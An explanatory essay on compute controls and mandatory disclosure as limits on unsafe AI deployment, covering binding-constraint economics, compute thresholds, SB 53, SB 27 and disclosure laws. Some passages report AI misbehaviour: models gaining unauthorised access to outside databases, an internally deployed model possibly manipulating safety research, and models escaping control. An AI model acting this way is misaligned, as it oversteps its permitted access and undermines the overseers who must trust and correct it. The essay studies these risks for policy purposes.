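# Compute controls and mandatory disclosure as limits on unsafe AI deployment

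## What it means for a limit on AI deployment to bind

Governments that want to keep unsafe artificial intelligence (AI) systems out of use have relied mainly on two kinds of rule. Compute controls deny, cap or track the computing power that developers need to build and run AI models. Mandatory disclosure requires companies and public bodies to publish what they know about their AI systems or report it to an authority. Economists say that a limit binds when it changes behaviour. Either kind of rule can fail to change which systems people use, because something else may already be stopping the systems it targets, or because developers may comply with it and deploy them anyway.

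### Deployment, compute and disclosure

Deployment means putting an AI system to use. This includes releasing a model to the public, but also a bank using a model to screen loan applicants, or an AI company's engineers using an unreleased model to write code. Use inside the developer's own company is called internal deployment, and a law written with public release in mind can easily fail to cover it. One reason to cover it, given in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), is that a model doing AI research inside the company could manipulate research that bears on safety if it had aims its makers never intended or if an attacker had tampered with it.

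Compute is computing power. For a whole training run it is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication. This is easy to confuse with the speed that chip makers quote, which is in operations per second. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for 100 days perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Training compute is what a developer uses to build a model. Inference compute is what anyone uses to run it afterwards, so only inference compute grows with the number of users. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists measurability as one of the attractions of compute for regulators, who can measure it by operations per second, memory or the links between devices. A compute threshold is a number of training FLOP above which legal duties begin, such as the 10²⁵ in the European Union's AI Act.

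Mandatory disclosure is a legal duty to publish information about an AI system or report it to an authority. This duty does not by itself let regulators halt a deployment. According to Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, the California and New York laws on frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) require disclosure but give regulators no such power.

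An open-weight model is one whose parameters (the numbers set by training) anyone can download and run. Once people have downloaded copies, the developer cannot recall them, so a rule that works by putting pressure on the developer no longer controls those copies.

### Binding and slack

The word "binding" comes from constrained optimisation, the mathematics of choosing the best option within a set of limits. The chooser picks x to make f(x) as large as possible, subject to limits such as g(x) ≤ b, where b is how much the limit allows. If g(x) is less than b at the best choice, the limit is slack, and raising b a little doesn't change the choice. If raising b a little would let the chooser reach a higher f(x), the limit binds. The gain per extra unit of b is the limit's shadow price, usually written λ, which is zero for a slack limit. If f(x) is measured in money, the shadow price is the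 most the chooser would pay for one more unit of b, even if no one sells such units.

Suppose a firm wants to deploy as many AI systems as it can. It has enough compute for 100, but an approval rule allows only 60, so it deploys 60. If its compute doubled, it could run 200 but would still deploy 60, which means the shadow price of compute is zero. If the rule allowed 10 more systems, the firm would deploy 70, so each extra approval is worth one deployment.

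A shadow price holds only for small changes from the firm's current position. Extra approvals are valuable until the firm reaches 100 deployments, after which compute binds and more approvals have no value. Regulators mostly tighten limits, and the size of the cut matters. Cutting the firm's compute from 100 to 70 has no effect, but cutting it to 50 reduces its deployments by 10, and the approval rule stops binding even though it hasn't changed. So compute "doesn't matter" for this firm only if the cut is small. If the firm has customers for only 40 systems, neither limit binds, however strict the approval rule looks.

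The arithmetic also assumes that every deployment uses up one fixed unit of each thing, but real developers can substitute. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes building governance mechanisms into new AI chips, and concedes that chips already in circulation would remain outside the scheme for a substantial period. It argues that governing new compute is enough because the ungoverned share shrinks as old chips are replaced. That may well be right in the long run, but in the meantime a rule on new chips does not bind any developer who has enough old ones.

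The number of rules is a poor measure of what they do. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) partly addresses this problem by grading governance arrangements in tiers. Basic controls on deployment earn only the bottom tier, and the upper tiers require arrangements that have led to a suspension, a withdrawal or a restriction. This is a better measure than the number of laws, but it can miss rules that work by deterrence. An approval rule can bind hard without any recorded refusals if firms with doubtful systems never apply.

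### Fewer deployments, or fewer unsafe ones

The discussion so far concerns how much AI is deployed. A safety rule is meant to reduce unsafe deployment specifically, and a limit can bind on deployment overall while doing little about the unsafe part.

Take 100 planned deployments, of which 20 are unsafe. One government imposes a cap that stops 30 of them at random. Another requires a test that catches 70% of the unsafe systems and wrongly fails 10% of the safe ones, and it blocks whatever fails. The average results look like this:

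| | Cap that stops 30 at random | Test that blocks failures |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe systems stopped | 6 | 14 |
| Safe systems stopped | 24 | 8 |
| Unsafe systems still in use | 14 | 6 |
| Unsafe share of what remains | 20% | about 8% |

The cap stops more deployments than the test, but the test stops more than twice as many unsafe ones. A random cap would have to stop 70 of the 100 systems to remove 14 unsafe ones, and the other 56 would be safe. The test does better because its hit rate is higher than its false-alarm rate. If it failed safe systems as often as unsafe ones, it would do no better than a random cap that stopped the same number of systems.

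Unsafe systems may be rarer than this. With 2 in 100 instead of 20, the same test would stop 1.4 unsafe systems on average and nearly 10 safe ones. That ratio is much worse, though still far better than a random cap's, which would stop 49 safe systems for each unsafe one. A cap is also unlikely to work at random. A firm that has to give up 30 deployments will give up the least profitable, and if careful systems cost more to build, the cap may remove fewer than 6 of the 20 unsafe ones, perhaps none. If the cap instead falls on the largest models, its value depends on whether those are the dangerous ones, as a compute threshold assumes.

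The test's figure of 14 unsafe systems removed also depends on someone blocking the systems that fail. If the law only required the developer to publish the result, and publication led to withdrawal half the time, the test would remove 7, barely more than the cap would.

A shortage of electricity could limit AI deployment even without a safety law. *Bank of England governor warns AI may need to be rationed* (Stan, 2026) reports Andrew Bailey's view that AI will soon outgrow the available power, which would force governments to choose between breakthroughs in healthcare, defence or other sectors. Such rationing would bind nearly everyone, but it would allocate power by sector rather than by safety, so a dangerous system in a favoured sector would keep its supply.

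A related dispute is over where a limit should act. Koonin, writing for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, argues that regulating the use of AI differs from regulating its development, and that people who conflate the two use the feasibility of use rules to make development rules look feasible. Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, likewise want rules to depend on the setting in which people use a system. A rule on use acts directly on the 100 deployments in the example. A rule on development affects them only if it keeps some models from being built or makes them safer before deployment. This route is less direct, but it can also stop people who ignore rules on use, because nobody can deploy a model that was never built.

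### Diagnosing what binds

In the examples, the limits came with numbers. In practice, analysts have to identify the constraints and estimate their shadow prices themselves. Development economists have worked on a version of this problem for two decades.

*Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) tries to explain why economic reforms that greatly helped some countries did very little in others. It criticizes governments for working from long lists of reforms and using their limited political capital on whichever seemed feasible. In its model, a small cut in one distortion, such as a tax or a market failure, raises welfare directly by that distortion's shadow price, λ. The cut also affects every other distorted activity, and these side effects can add to the gain or reduce it and are nearly impossible to know in advance. The paper therefore recommends starting with the distortion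 whose λ looks largest, because a large direct gain is the least likely to be cancelled by side effects. This most binding constraint need not be the biggest distortion. For example, a country that taxes foreign borrowing very heavily may gain almost nothing from lifting the tax if its firms see little worth investing in.

Their main illustration is Brazil and El Salvador. Both had carried out serious reforms but were growing slowly, with low savings, low investment and little schooling. A shortage of savings was the binding limit only in Brazil, a difference that shows in the price of borrowing but not in these quantities. In 1998 Brazil was paying a real overnight interest rate of over 30% and had foreign debts worth 460% of its exports, both signs that savings were very scarce. El Salvador had an investment-grade credit rating and the lowest lending rates in a sample of 16 Latin American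 countries, and its banks had more money than local borrowers wanted. When its emigrants sent home much more money, domestic saving fell by almost the same amount and investment did not change. El Salvador's problem was the low return on investment.

The Dominican Republic is a warning about what can happen after a binding constraint is relaxed. Its economy grew fast for more than a decade after fairly modest reforms, until a banking crisis in 2002. Hausmann and colleagues interpret the crisis as the result of growth raising the shadow price of other constraints, such as weak institutions, until one of them became binding.

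Growth economists look for the binding constraint in order to remove it, whereas an AI safety regulator wants a limit that binds and holds. The regulator also has a different objective from the firm. A rule's shadow price to a developer measures what the developer would gain from loosening it, and that gain can be large even when the rule prevents no harm. Knock-on effects also matter here, as they do in growth economics. A strict rule on public release, with none on internal use, might simply lead a developer to use a risky model internally instead.

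*Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner, 2008) turned the framework into practical methods, including four tests that have become standard for telling from outside whether a limit binds. *Constraints Analysis*, the method that the Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC), a US aid agency, uses to choose its projects, states these tests as plain questions. *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* (Santos and Hani, 2021) applies them to a country's supply of skills.

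#### Is the shadow price high?

If a factor is scarce relative to demand, people will pay a premium for it. A low quantity alone doesn't prove scarcity, since a country may have little lending because nobody wants to borrow, to use MCC's example. The equivalent test for an AI rule is how much a developer would give up to have it loosened slightly. For a chip restriction, one could compare what barred and permitted buyers pay for the same chip. The ordinary market price wouldn't show whether the restriction binds, since chips may be expensive simply because everybody wants them, with or without the law. Santos and Hani caution that observed prices can lose their meaning under subsidies, ceilings or rationing, in which case the analyst has to estimate a shadow price. A disclosure duty has no market price, so the nearest measure would be the money companies spend, or the releases they delay,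 to avoid publishing.

#### Do outcomes move when the limit moves?

In growth economics, relaxing a binding constraint should increase investment. If a limit on AI deployment binds, some developers should cancel, delay or alter a deployment when the law takes effect or its threshold changes. If the limit is a safety rule, those deployments should be disproportionately unsafe ones. Growth economists struggle to test for binding constraints because factors such as returns to schooling change so slowly, whereas AI models and prices change so much within a few months that a simple before-and-after comparison would mix the rule's effect with the effects of other changes. Comparing developers just above a threshold with those just below it would be more convincing.

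#### Do people pay to get round it?

Attempts to evade a limit are evidence that it burdens firms, much as a farmer's purchase of a generator is evidence that the power grid is unreliable. For AI, this evidence would include smuggled chips, training runs moved abroad, or models that stop suspiciously short of a threshold. But evasion doesn't show that the limit is effective. If the firm in the first example pays a broker to slip its other 40 systems past the approval rule, the rule costs the firm money without preventing anything. An absence of evasion is also hard to interpret, because it is equally consistent with a perfectly enforced rule and one that doesn't constrain anyone.

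#### Do those who need it least do best?

Hausmann's own example is the Sahara, in a passage Hahn quotes in the World Bank blog post *Dani Rodrik on camels and economic growth*. Camels thrive there and hippopotamuses don't, which suggests that water limits animal life. If a compute limit binds, developers who need little compute should gain ground on those who need a lot. These could include makers of small models or companies that rely on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If a disclosure duty binds, firms that are exempt or have nothing awkward to report should have the advantage.

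Rodrik used the camels to argue that asking successful firms about their problems can mislead the analyst, because the constraint affects those firms least. Hahn replied that a camel in a desert would still worry about water, and suggested separating the constraints that hold back existing firms from those that keep new firms from appearing. This distinction matters for AI because developers that comply with a law can describe what it costs them, but a deployment that the law prevented, or a company that never started, leaves nobody to interview.

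MCC wants clear and consistent evidence from the tests before it calls a constraint binding, and it typically identifies only two or three per country. This standard is hard to meet even for economies with decades of statistics. Leipziger and Zagha, writing from inside the World Bank, found in *Getting Out of the Rut* that the advice to tackle the most binding constraints was "easier said than done". Evidence on AI rules is newer and thinner, and will mostly bear on one or two of the tests.

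### The other "binding constraint" on AI

Writing about AI often uses the phrase "binding constraint", but usually to answer a different question, namely what is slowing adoption. The Tony Blair Institute's *Delivering AI Impact* applies it to weak data systems, unreliable power, limited access to compute and institutions not designed for digital services. In one scenario in the Bank for International Settlements' *Annual Economic Report 2026*, the binding constraint is demand, and productivity stalls because too few people can buy what additional capacity would produce. Gillett (2026), in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, names the electricity grid. Among senior technology executives whom PYMNTS (2026) surveyed, 71% named their own organisation as the greater constraint on AI performance and 11% named the technology. *The Deployment Wall* (2026) similarly argues that because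 every company can now get much the same frontier models, differences in results must come from how well each company absorbs them.

These answers conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different objectives (construction, growth, company performance, public services). None of them identifies which limit keeps unsafe systems out of use. They matter to that question only because an adoption problem can stop a safety rule from binding. *Beyond Model Readiness* (2026) observes that a hospital may be generally ready for AI and still lack the referral pathways, data-sharing or staff training that a particular model needs. Such a hospital will not deploy the model even if the law allows it, so a rule against deploying it would appear to work until the hospital filled those gaps.

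## The case for controlling compute

Building a frontier model takes data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. Supporters of compute controls argue that compute is the only one of these that a government can readily find, count and withhold. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of their reasoning. Its nineteen authors, who include OpenAI staff and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, disagree about which compute policies are desirable, if any, but they defend the narrower claim that compute gives governments an unusually good means of governing AI.

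### Why compute is easier to govern than the other inputs

The argument starts from four properties of compute. The first is that it is detectable, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips in large data centres. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. A site that size needs permits and a power supply, and it will usually show up in satellite images. The images don't show which models are running, so an inspector would also need the owner's records.

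Compute is excludable, meaning whoever holds a chip can stop other people from using it. Data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to withhold, because anyone can copy them once they are public. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

Compute is also quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips, whereas nobody has a comparable measure of how good a research team is.

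Finally, very few companies make the chips. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, depends on those machines to make the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips. A government with influence over two or three companies could affect the supply of AI chips almost everywhere. A rival would struggle to replace them quickly, since the lithography machines alone took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

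Controls on compute can work only if developers cannot easily do without it. Sastry and colleagues point to scaling laws, the finding that a model's prediction errors fall smoothly as its developer adds compute, data and parameters. Between 2010 and 2023, the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months and grew 350 million-fold. Compute per dollar took two years or more to double, so much of the growth came from companies spending more. That spending shows that compute limits what developers can build, but it does not show that a compute rule would keep unsafe systems out of use.

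### From the chip factory to the running copy

One company designs a chip, and a factory makes it. After testing, the chip goes to a data centre, where a developer owns or rents it. The developer trains a model by running thousands of chips together. Training produces a file of parameters, which the developer copies onto other chips to serve users.

Control gets harder from chip manufacture to model training to deployment. A handful of companies make the chips, and at most a few dozen organisations train frontier models. But running one copy of a finished model may take only a few dozen chips, so anyone with the model file and that much hardware can run it.

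This is the main reason Sastry and colleagues give for regulating development as well as deployment. A regulator can't reliably find every copy of a model, particularly if the developer has published the parameters or a criminal group has stolen them. A model may also cause harm out of proportion to the setting where it is used. If one person gets a model to design a dangerous pathogen, the design can spread even if nobody else uses the model. Internal deployment can be especially risky, since a model inside the company may have easier access to private code and its own parameters. Rules that depend on the setting of use, which Frazier and Reddie prefer, would work poorly in all of these cases.

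The same argument implies a limit on what compute controls can do about deployment. Running models takes more compute in total than training them, and a chatbot with millions of users needs data centres that a government can find. A small group running a downloaded model doesn't need such data centres, and according to the paper, compute governance works less well in that case.

"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" argues that control over compute could give governments three capacities. Visibility is knowing who is building advanced AI, for example through a registry of chips. Allocation is influencing which systems get built, by whom and how fast, perhaps by giving more compute to defensive research. Enforcement is making developers follow other rules, for example by cutting off those who break them. The paper also recommends that governments leave small-scale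 computing alone and control compute in advance only where the risk justifies it, because badly designed controls could threaten privacy and concentrate power.

### Compute as a trigger for other duties

A compute threshold determines which models' developers have duties such as testing the models or reporting to an authority. Any effect on deployment comes from those duties, since the threshold itself doesn't reduce anyone's compute.

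*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends thresholds as an initial filter. Training compute is easy to calculate, a developer can estimate it before training starts, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the developer's secrets. Models that use more compute also cost more to train, so a threshold mostly spares small companies. Tests of what a model can do are a better guide to danger, but a regulator can't run them before the model is trained.

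Heim and Koessler also respond to the worry that developers will evade a compute threshold. A developer who uses less compute to stay under the threshold will generally end up with a less capable and therefore less risky model, which is part of what the regulator wanted. This argument assumes that training methods stay the same, and they acknowledge that better algorithms gradually lower the compute needed for a given capability.

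In their view, crossing the threshold should lead to notification and evaluation, and the evaluation results, rather than compute alone, should determine which safety measures a developer must take. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo et al., 2025) similarly treats a threshold as a trigger for further scrutiny and calls for a procedure for updating it. It adds that a court could consider training compute when deciding whether a developer should have foreseen some harm, even where no law sets a threshold.

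The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at full speed, so 1,000 of them would take about a year to reach the threshold. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above the threshold poses "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm to society. The company behind the model must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, secure it against attack and report serious incidents.

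The American figure is ten times higher. In 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set 10²⁶ operations as the threshold for reporting to the federal government. President Trump later revoked the order. California's governor vetoed a 2024 bill, SB 1047, that also relied on a compute threshold. The state then passed SB 53, which covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) describes SB 53 as the first American legislation with a minimum compute threshold.

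Most of SB 53's duties fall on developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must write, follow and publish a safety framework for their frontier models, according to the bill digest on CalMatters, a California news site. The law also requires incident reports and protects whistleblowers. Its stated purpose is to track the frontier of research and alert policymakers and the public to serious risks (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Legislators narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. They dropped independent audits and excluded foundation models below the compute threshold, so the law doesn't cover dangerous models trained with less compute.

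Whether a model crosses a threshold can depend on which compute its developer counts. Estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run, in which the model learns from a large general dataset. The EU also counts later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because scaling laws describe that stage and developers fine-tune the same model many times. But they cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can add as much capability as 5 to 20 times more training compute, so a risk filter that counts only pre-training can miss large gains in capability.

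### Compute as something to monitor

Governments can also monitor compute without restricting access to it. They could require cloud providers to identify customers who rent large clusters, or require developers to report large training runs. Executive Order 14110 required companies to report the location and computing power of any cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second.

The argument for monitoring is that other rules depend on it. A regulator can't punish a developer for skipping required safety measures during training if nobody knows they were skipped. Sastry and colleagues make the same point about treaties, since countries are more likely to accept limits if they can check that others are complying. Monitoring alone, though, doesn't restrict what a developer can deploy.

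### Compute as a brake

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) makes a more ambitious proposal, a "Compute Pause Button" for halting any training run above a set limit. Manufacturers would build chips that stop working beyond a set amount of computation or without a valid licence. Authorities would track chips from the factory to the customer, and governments would restrict production and exports. The paper compares this system to income tax, where the law sets the rate, employers withhold the money and auditors look for cheating.

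Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer a compute limit to a test of dangerous capabilities because a test can't detect a failure that nobody thought to look for. They would still use general capability tests to update the limit, which regulators could lower if a new model matched an older one with less compute. They admit that some of the hardware isn't ready and that governments may not have the will to use it.

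Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligent AI, have drafted a treaty along these lines. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* calls for a coalition led by the United States and China to ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and to require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Several existing models exceed that upper limit, which is a tenth of the EU's threshold. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

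To enforce the ban, members would locate existing chips, track new ones and inspect how people use them. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 in 2025) in one place. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, 16 of them would take 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach 10²⁴. A small hidden site could therefore do training that should require approval, but banned training would be very slow.

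The treaty would also restrict research, because better algorithms could otherwise produce more capable models under the same FLOP limit. This is a large concession for a scheme built on compute, since research is much harder to detect than a data centre. Scher and colleagues also think one country acting alone would be of limited use. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They say the political will for the treaty doesn't exist yet.

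The treaty would let people keep using today's AI. It is meant to prevent future models that would be too dangerous to deploy, and it would do little about unsafe uses of existing models.

### Moving compute out of research

A newer paper, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), suggests that AI companies slow down by using a smaller share of their compute to make models more capable, without changing their total compute. The method has four steps.

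The company logs every job on its chips, recording the chip hours, the type of chip and who ran the job. For research jobs, it also records which code and datasets were used. It then converts the hours on different chips into a common unit and sorts the jobs, partly with AI and partly by hand. Anything that makes models more capable counts as capabilities work, even if it also helps safety. This includes experiments on algorithms, training, and internal use of AI models to help with either. The company also estimates how much of its compute sits idle.

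Next, it publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of around 30 randomly chosen projects that it classed as non-capabilities work. A project's chance of selection depends on how much compute it used. If a tenth of the compute in this class were in fact used for capabilities work, a sample of 30 would include at least one such project about 96% of the time, though a reader would still have to recognise it from the description. Finally, an outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

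In Dean and Larsen's example, a company that isn't pacing itself puts 66% of its compute into capabilities research, including 2 percentage points for customer traffic that it later uses for training. Another 19% serves customers, and the rest goes to safeguards, other research and idle chips. With pacing, capabilities research falls to 20% and serving customers rises to 51%.

If total compute stays the same, capabilities research loses about 70% of its compute while customers get more than twice as much. The proposal would therefore slow down new models and probably increase use of existing ones. That reduces unsafe deployment only if the existing models are safe enough to use more widely. Limiting research to a share of compute also allows it to grow with the company. Once total compute reached 3.3 times its starting level, a 20% share would equal the original 66%.

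Much depends on honest classification. Dean and Larsen say that their basic method would fail if a company were under strong pressure to cheat, but that extra auditing could keep the error to about 6%.

### California's SB 27

On 7 December 2026, State Senator Josh Becker introduced a California bill that would require a limit of this kind. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe the bill in detail in *Analyzing SB 27*. They support it and advised one of its sponsors, the Secure AI Project.

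SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, applies to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) quotes Becker as saying it would cover the five labs moving fastest. From 1 April 2027, the bill would cap the share of their compute that these developers could use for frontier research and development, including training, experiments and AI agents that do research.

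The bill would also make developers wait before using a new model in their own research. For a certain time after last changing a model's parameters, a developer could only train and evaluate the model, serve it to customers, or use it for safety and security. A company could sell a new model on the day it was finished but couldn't yet use it to help build the next one. The purpose is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors.

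Lifland and colleagues expect the cap to slow research immediately and the delay to matter more once AI systems do most of the research themselves. The bill leaves both numbers blank, so nobody can say yet whether either limit would constrain companies. For the company in Dean and Larsen's example, a 70% cap would require no cut in research, but a 50% cap would require a large one.

The bill would also let California's Office of Emergency Services require developers to devote a minimum share of compute to reducing risk, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Developers would have to publish monthly reports on how they divide their compute.

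Competition between developers is a large part of the argument for putting the limits into law. *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* (White) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke at the bill's launch, said companies neglect basic safety practices because they fear falling behind. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, but a legal cap would slow all the leading companies at once. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) endorses SB 27 but says he would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier, for fear that the state would implement it badly or too aggressively. He changed his mind because he thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. He also notes that one OpenAI employee who likes other parts of the bill has doubts about capping a fraction of compute.

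Lifland and colleagues support the bill but have serious worries about it. Their main one is that neither limit covers models below 10²⁵ FLOP, so a company could do its research with smaller models, which are improving quickly. They also think the bill may come too late. Independent checks on the compute reports would start only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap. They hope the bill would gain a year or so, but they call this quite optimistic. Congress could also stop the bill from taking effect, since a draft federal bill would override state laws on AI development for three years.

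### What the case assumes

Regulating AI by compute assumes that the amount of compute used to train a model indicates how dangerous the model is. This relationship can be loose when crossing a compute threshold only triggers testing and paperwork, because those requirements are a small burden on the developer of a harmless model. A ban on models above the threshold requires a much closer relationship. If developers can build dangerous models with less and less compute, a fixed limit will miss them, and regulators will have to keep lowering it until it covers ordinary computing.

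Caps on compute depend on governments being able to find the chips, know what people are doing with them and keep them from smugglers. Governments are most likely to manage this while a few companies make all the advanced chips. A cap on research compute also needs an auditor who can tell capabilities work from safety work. The limits have to cover every developer that could reach the frontier soon, or the slowdown will last only until a developer outside them catches up.

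The link to deployment is the least direct part of the case. The treaty, the reallocation plan and SB 27 would all let people keep using existing models, and a developer under SB 27 could still sell a new model to the public immediately. These proposals make AI use safer if most of the dangerous models have not been built yet, and if researchers and governments use the extra time to make those models safer or decide against building them. If the unsafe systems are mostly already in use, or need little compute to run, even a strict limit on training could leave them unaffected.

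## The case for mandatory disclosure

A regulator who knows how much compute went into a model still doesn't know what the model can do. The developer's staff know much more, because they have tested the model and may have used it for months before anyone outside sees it. Supporters of mandatory disclosure want the law to require developers to share this knowledge while other people can still act on it.

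### Acting before the evidence is in

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) is the standard statement of the argument. Governor Gavin Newsom asked for the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. It starts from the "evidence dilemma", a problem taken from an international scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio. A government that acts early may choose measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if it waits for stronger evidence, it may be too late to reduce the harm if capabilities jump in the meantime.

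Bommasani and colleagues recommend rules that generate evidence. A duty to publish a model's test results is a fairly small burden if the model turns out to be harmless. It also lets the government find out earlier if the model is dangerous and write a stricter rule with some idea of what the rule should cover.

In 2024, major AI developers still left much undisclosed. That year's Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 14 of them on how much they made public. The average score was 47% for information about risks, 31% for measures to reduce them and 15% for how people used the models.

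The report's main historical warning comes from the tobacco industry. Cigarette companies confirmed in their own research that smoking was harmful, while publicly campaigning to cast doubt on the evidence. The first American warning label, in 1966, was a single mild sentence. Much of what the companies knew came out only through lawsuits, which led to a 1998 settlement worth an estimated $200 billion or more over 25 years. In the second example, from the oil industry, ExxonMobil's researchers predicted global warming fairly accurately while the company publicly called such projections speculative.

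Bommasani and colleagues compare the incentives of AI developers and tobacco companies, but say they aren't accusing AI developers of the same motives. A company that profits from a product and holds the best evidence against it has a reason to withhold that evidence. But independent studies had linked smoking to lung cancer by the 1950s, and the industry still confused the public. The tobacco case therefore supports disclosure, but it also shows why publication may not be enough, as the report acknowledges.

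### "Trust but verify"

The report recommends a "trust but verify" approach. Under the law, developers design their own safety practices and publish the evidence behind them, because they understand their systems best. Outsiders then check what the developers have said. The scheme includes legal protection for whistleblowers and independent researchers, since both can expose a false or incomplete account.

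*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, sets out how California should put mandatory disclosure into practice. It describes SB 53 as a first step meant to produce evidence for later policy. It argues that the need has grown since the law passed because once hypothetical risks are now documented. Models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

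Support also comes from people usually wary of regulation. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), written by John Bailey for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, compares the California, New York and Illinois laws. It calls mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. A law that required a specific safety test might be out of date within a year, but a duty to publish whatever tests the developer ran would not.

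Companies object that disclosure exposes trade secrets and helps attackers. Bommasani and colleagues reply that companies already have much of the information and competitors already know some of it, so publishing it would do little harm. General facts about a model's risks can be public, while details of a specific weakness should go first to the people who can fix it. Disclosure rules also raise a constitutional issue, and American courts are more likely to uphold a duty to publish "purely factual and uncontroversial" information than one that compels a company to state opinions.

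The authors also expect disclosure to change how developers compete, creating what they call a "race to the top". If every company's safety practices are public and verified, a company that cuts corners will stand out, and customers and critics can react. This prediction depends on customers caring enough about safety to switch.

Disclosure has also been much easier to pass than stronger rules. Newsom signed SB 53 a year after vetoing the stricter SB 1047. New York's Senate passed the final version of its law by 58 votes to 1, according to PolicyRisk's bill tracker *New York S 8828*. President Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws did not stop the three disclosure laws, though GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* credits it with rolling back or narrowing other laws in Colorado, Utah and Texas. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat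 in Congress circulated a draft that would make the approach of the three disclosure laws federal law.

### What the laws require

The three state laws are similar because New York and Illinois borrowed heavily from California. In the European Union, by contrast, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet the AI Act's duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still show that it complies with the Act. The table covers the code's chapter on safety and security.

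| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ FLOP and annual revenue above $500 million | Much the same group | Much the same group | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Safety framework | Public | Public | Public | Goes to the EU's AI Office, with a public summary where needed |
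| Report at release | Public, with a summary of risk assessments | Much the same | Much the same | Full report to the AI Office, with a public summary where needed |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who work on serious risks | No separate section in the Act | Protection for staff who raise safety concerns | Signatories promise not to retaliate |
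| Outside checks | Developer describes its use of third parties | Much the same | Annual independent audit | External evaluators, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for frameworks and audits | AI Act duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

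Developers release the same models across the country, so the state laws have effects well beyond those states. Dougherty (2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), calls the result a de facto national standard.

All three state laws centre on the safety framework. In California, the framework must explain how the developer decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and how the developer addresses that risk before releasing the model or using it extensively internally. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the full text of the law, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident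 must also involve one of three things: expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. A model that gives many people bad medical advice would normally fall outside the definition.

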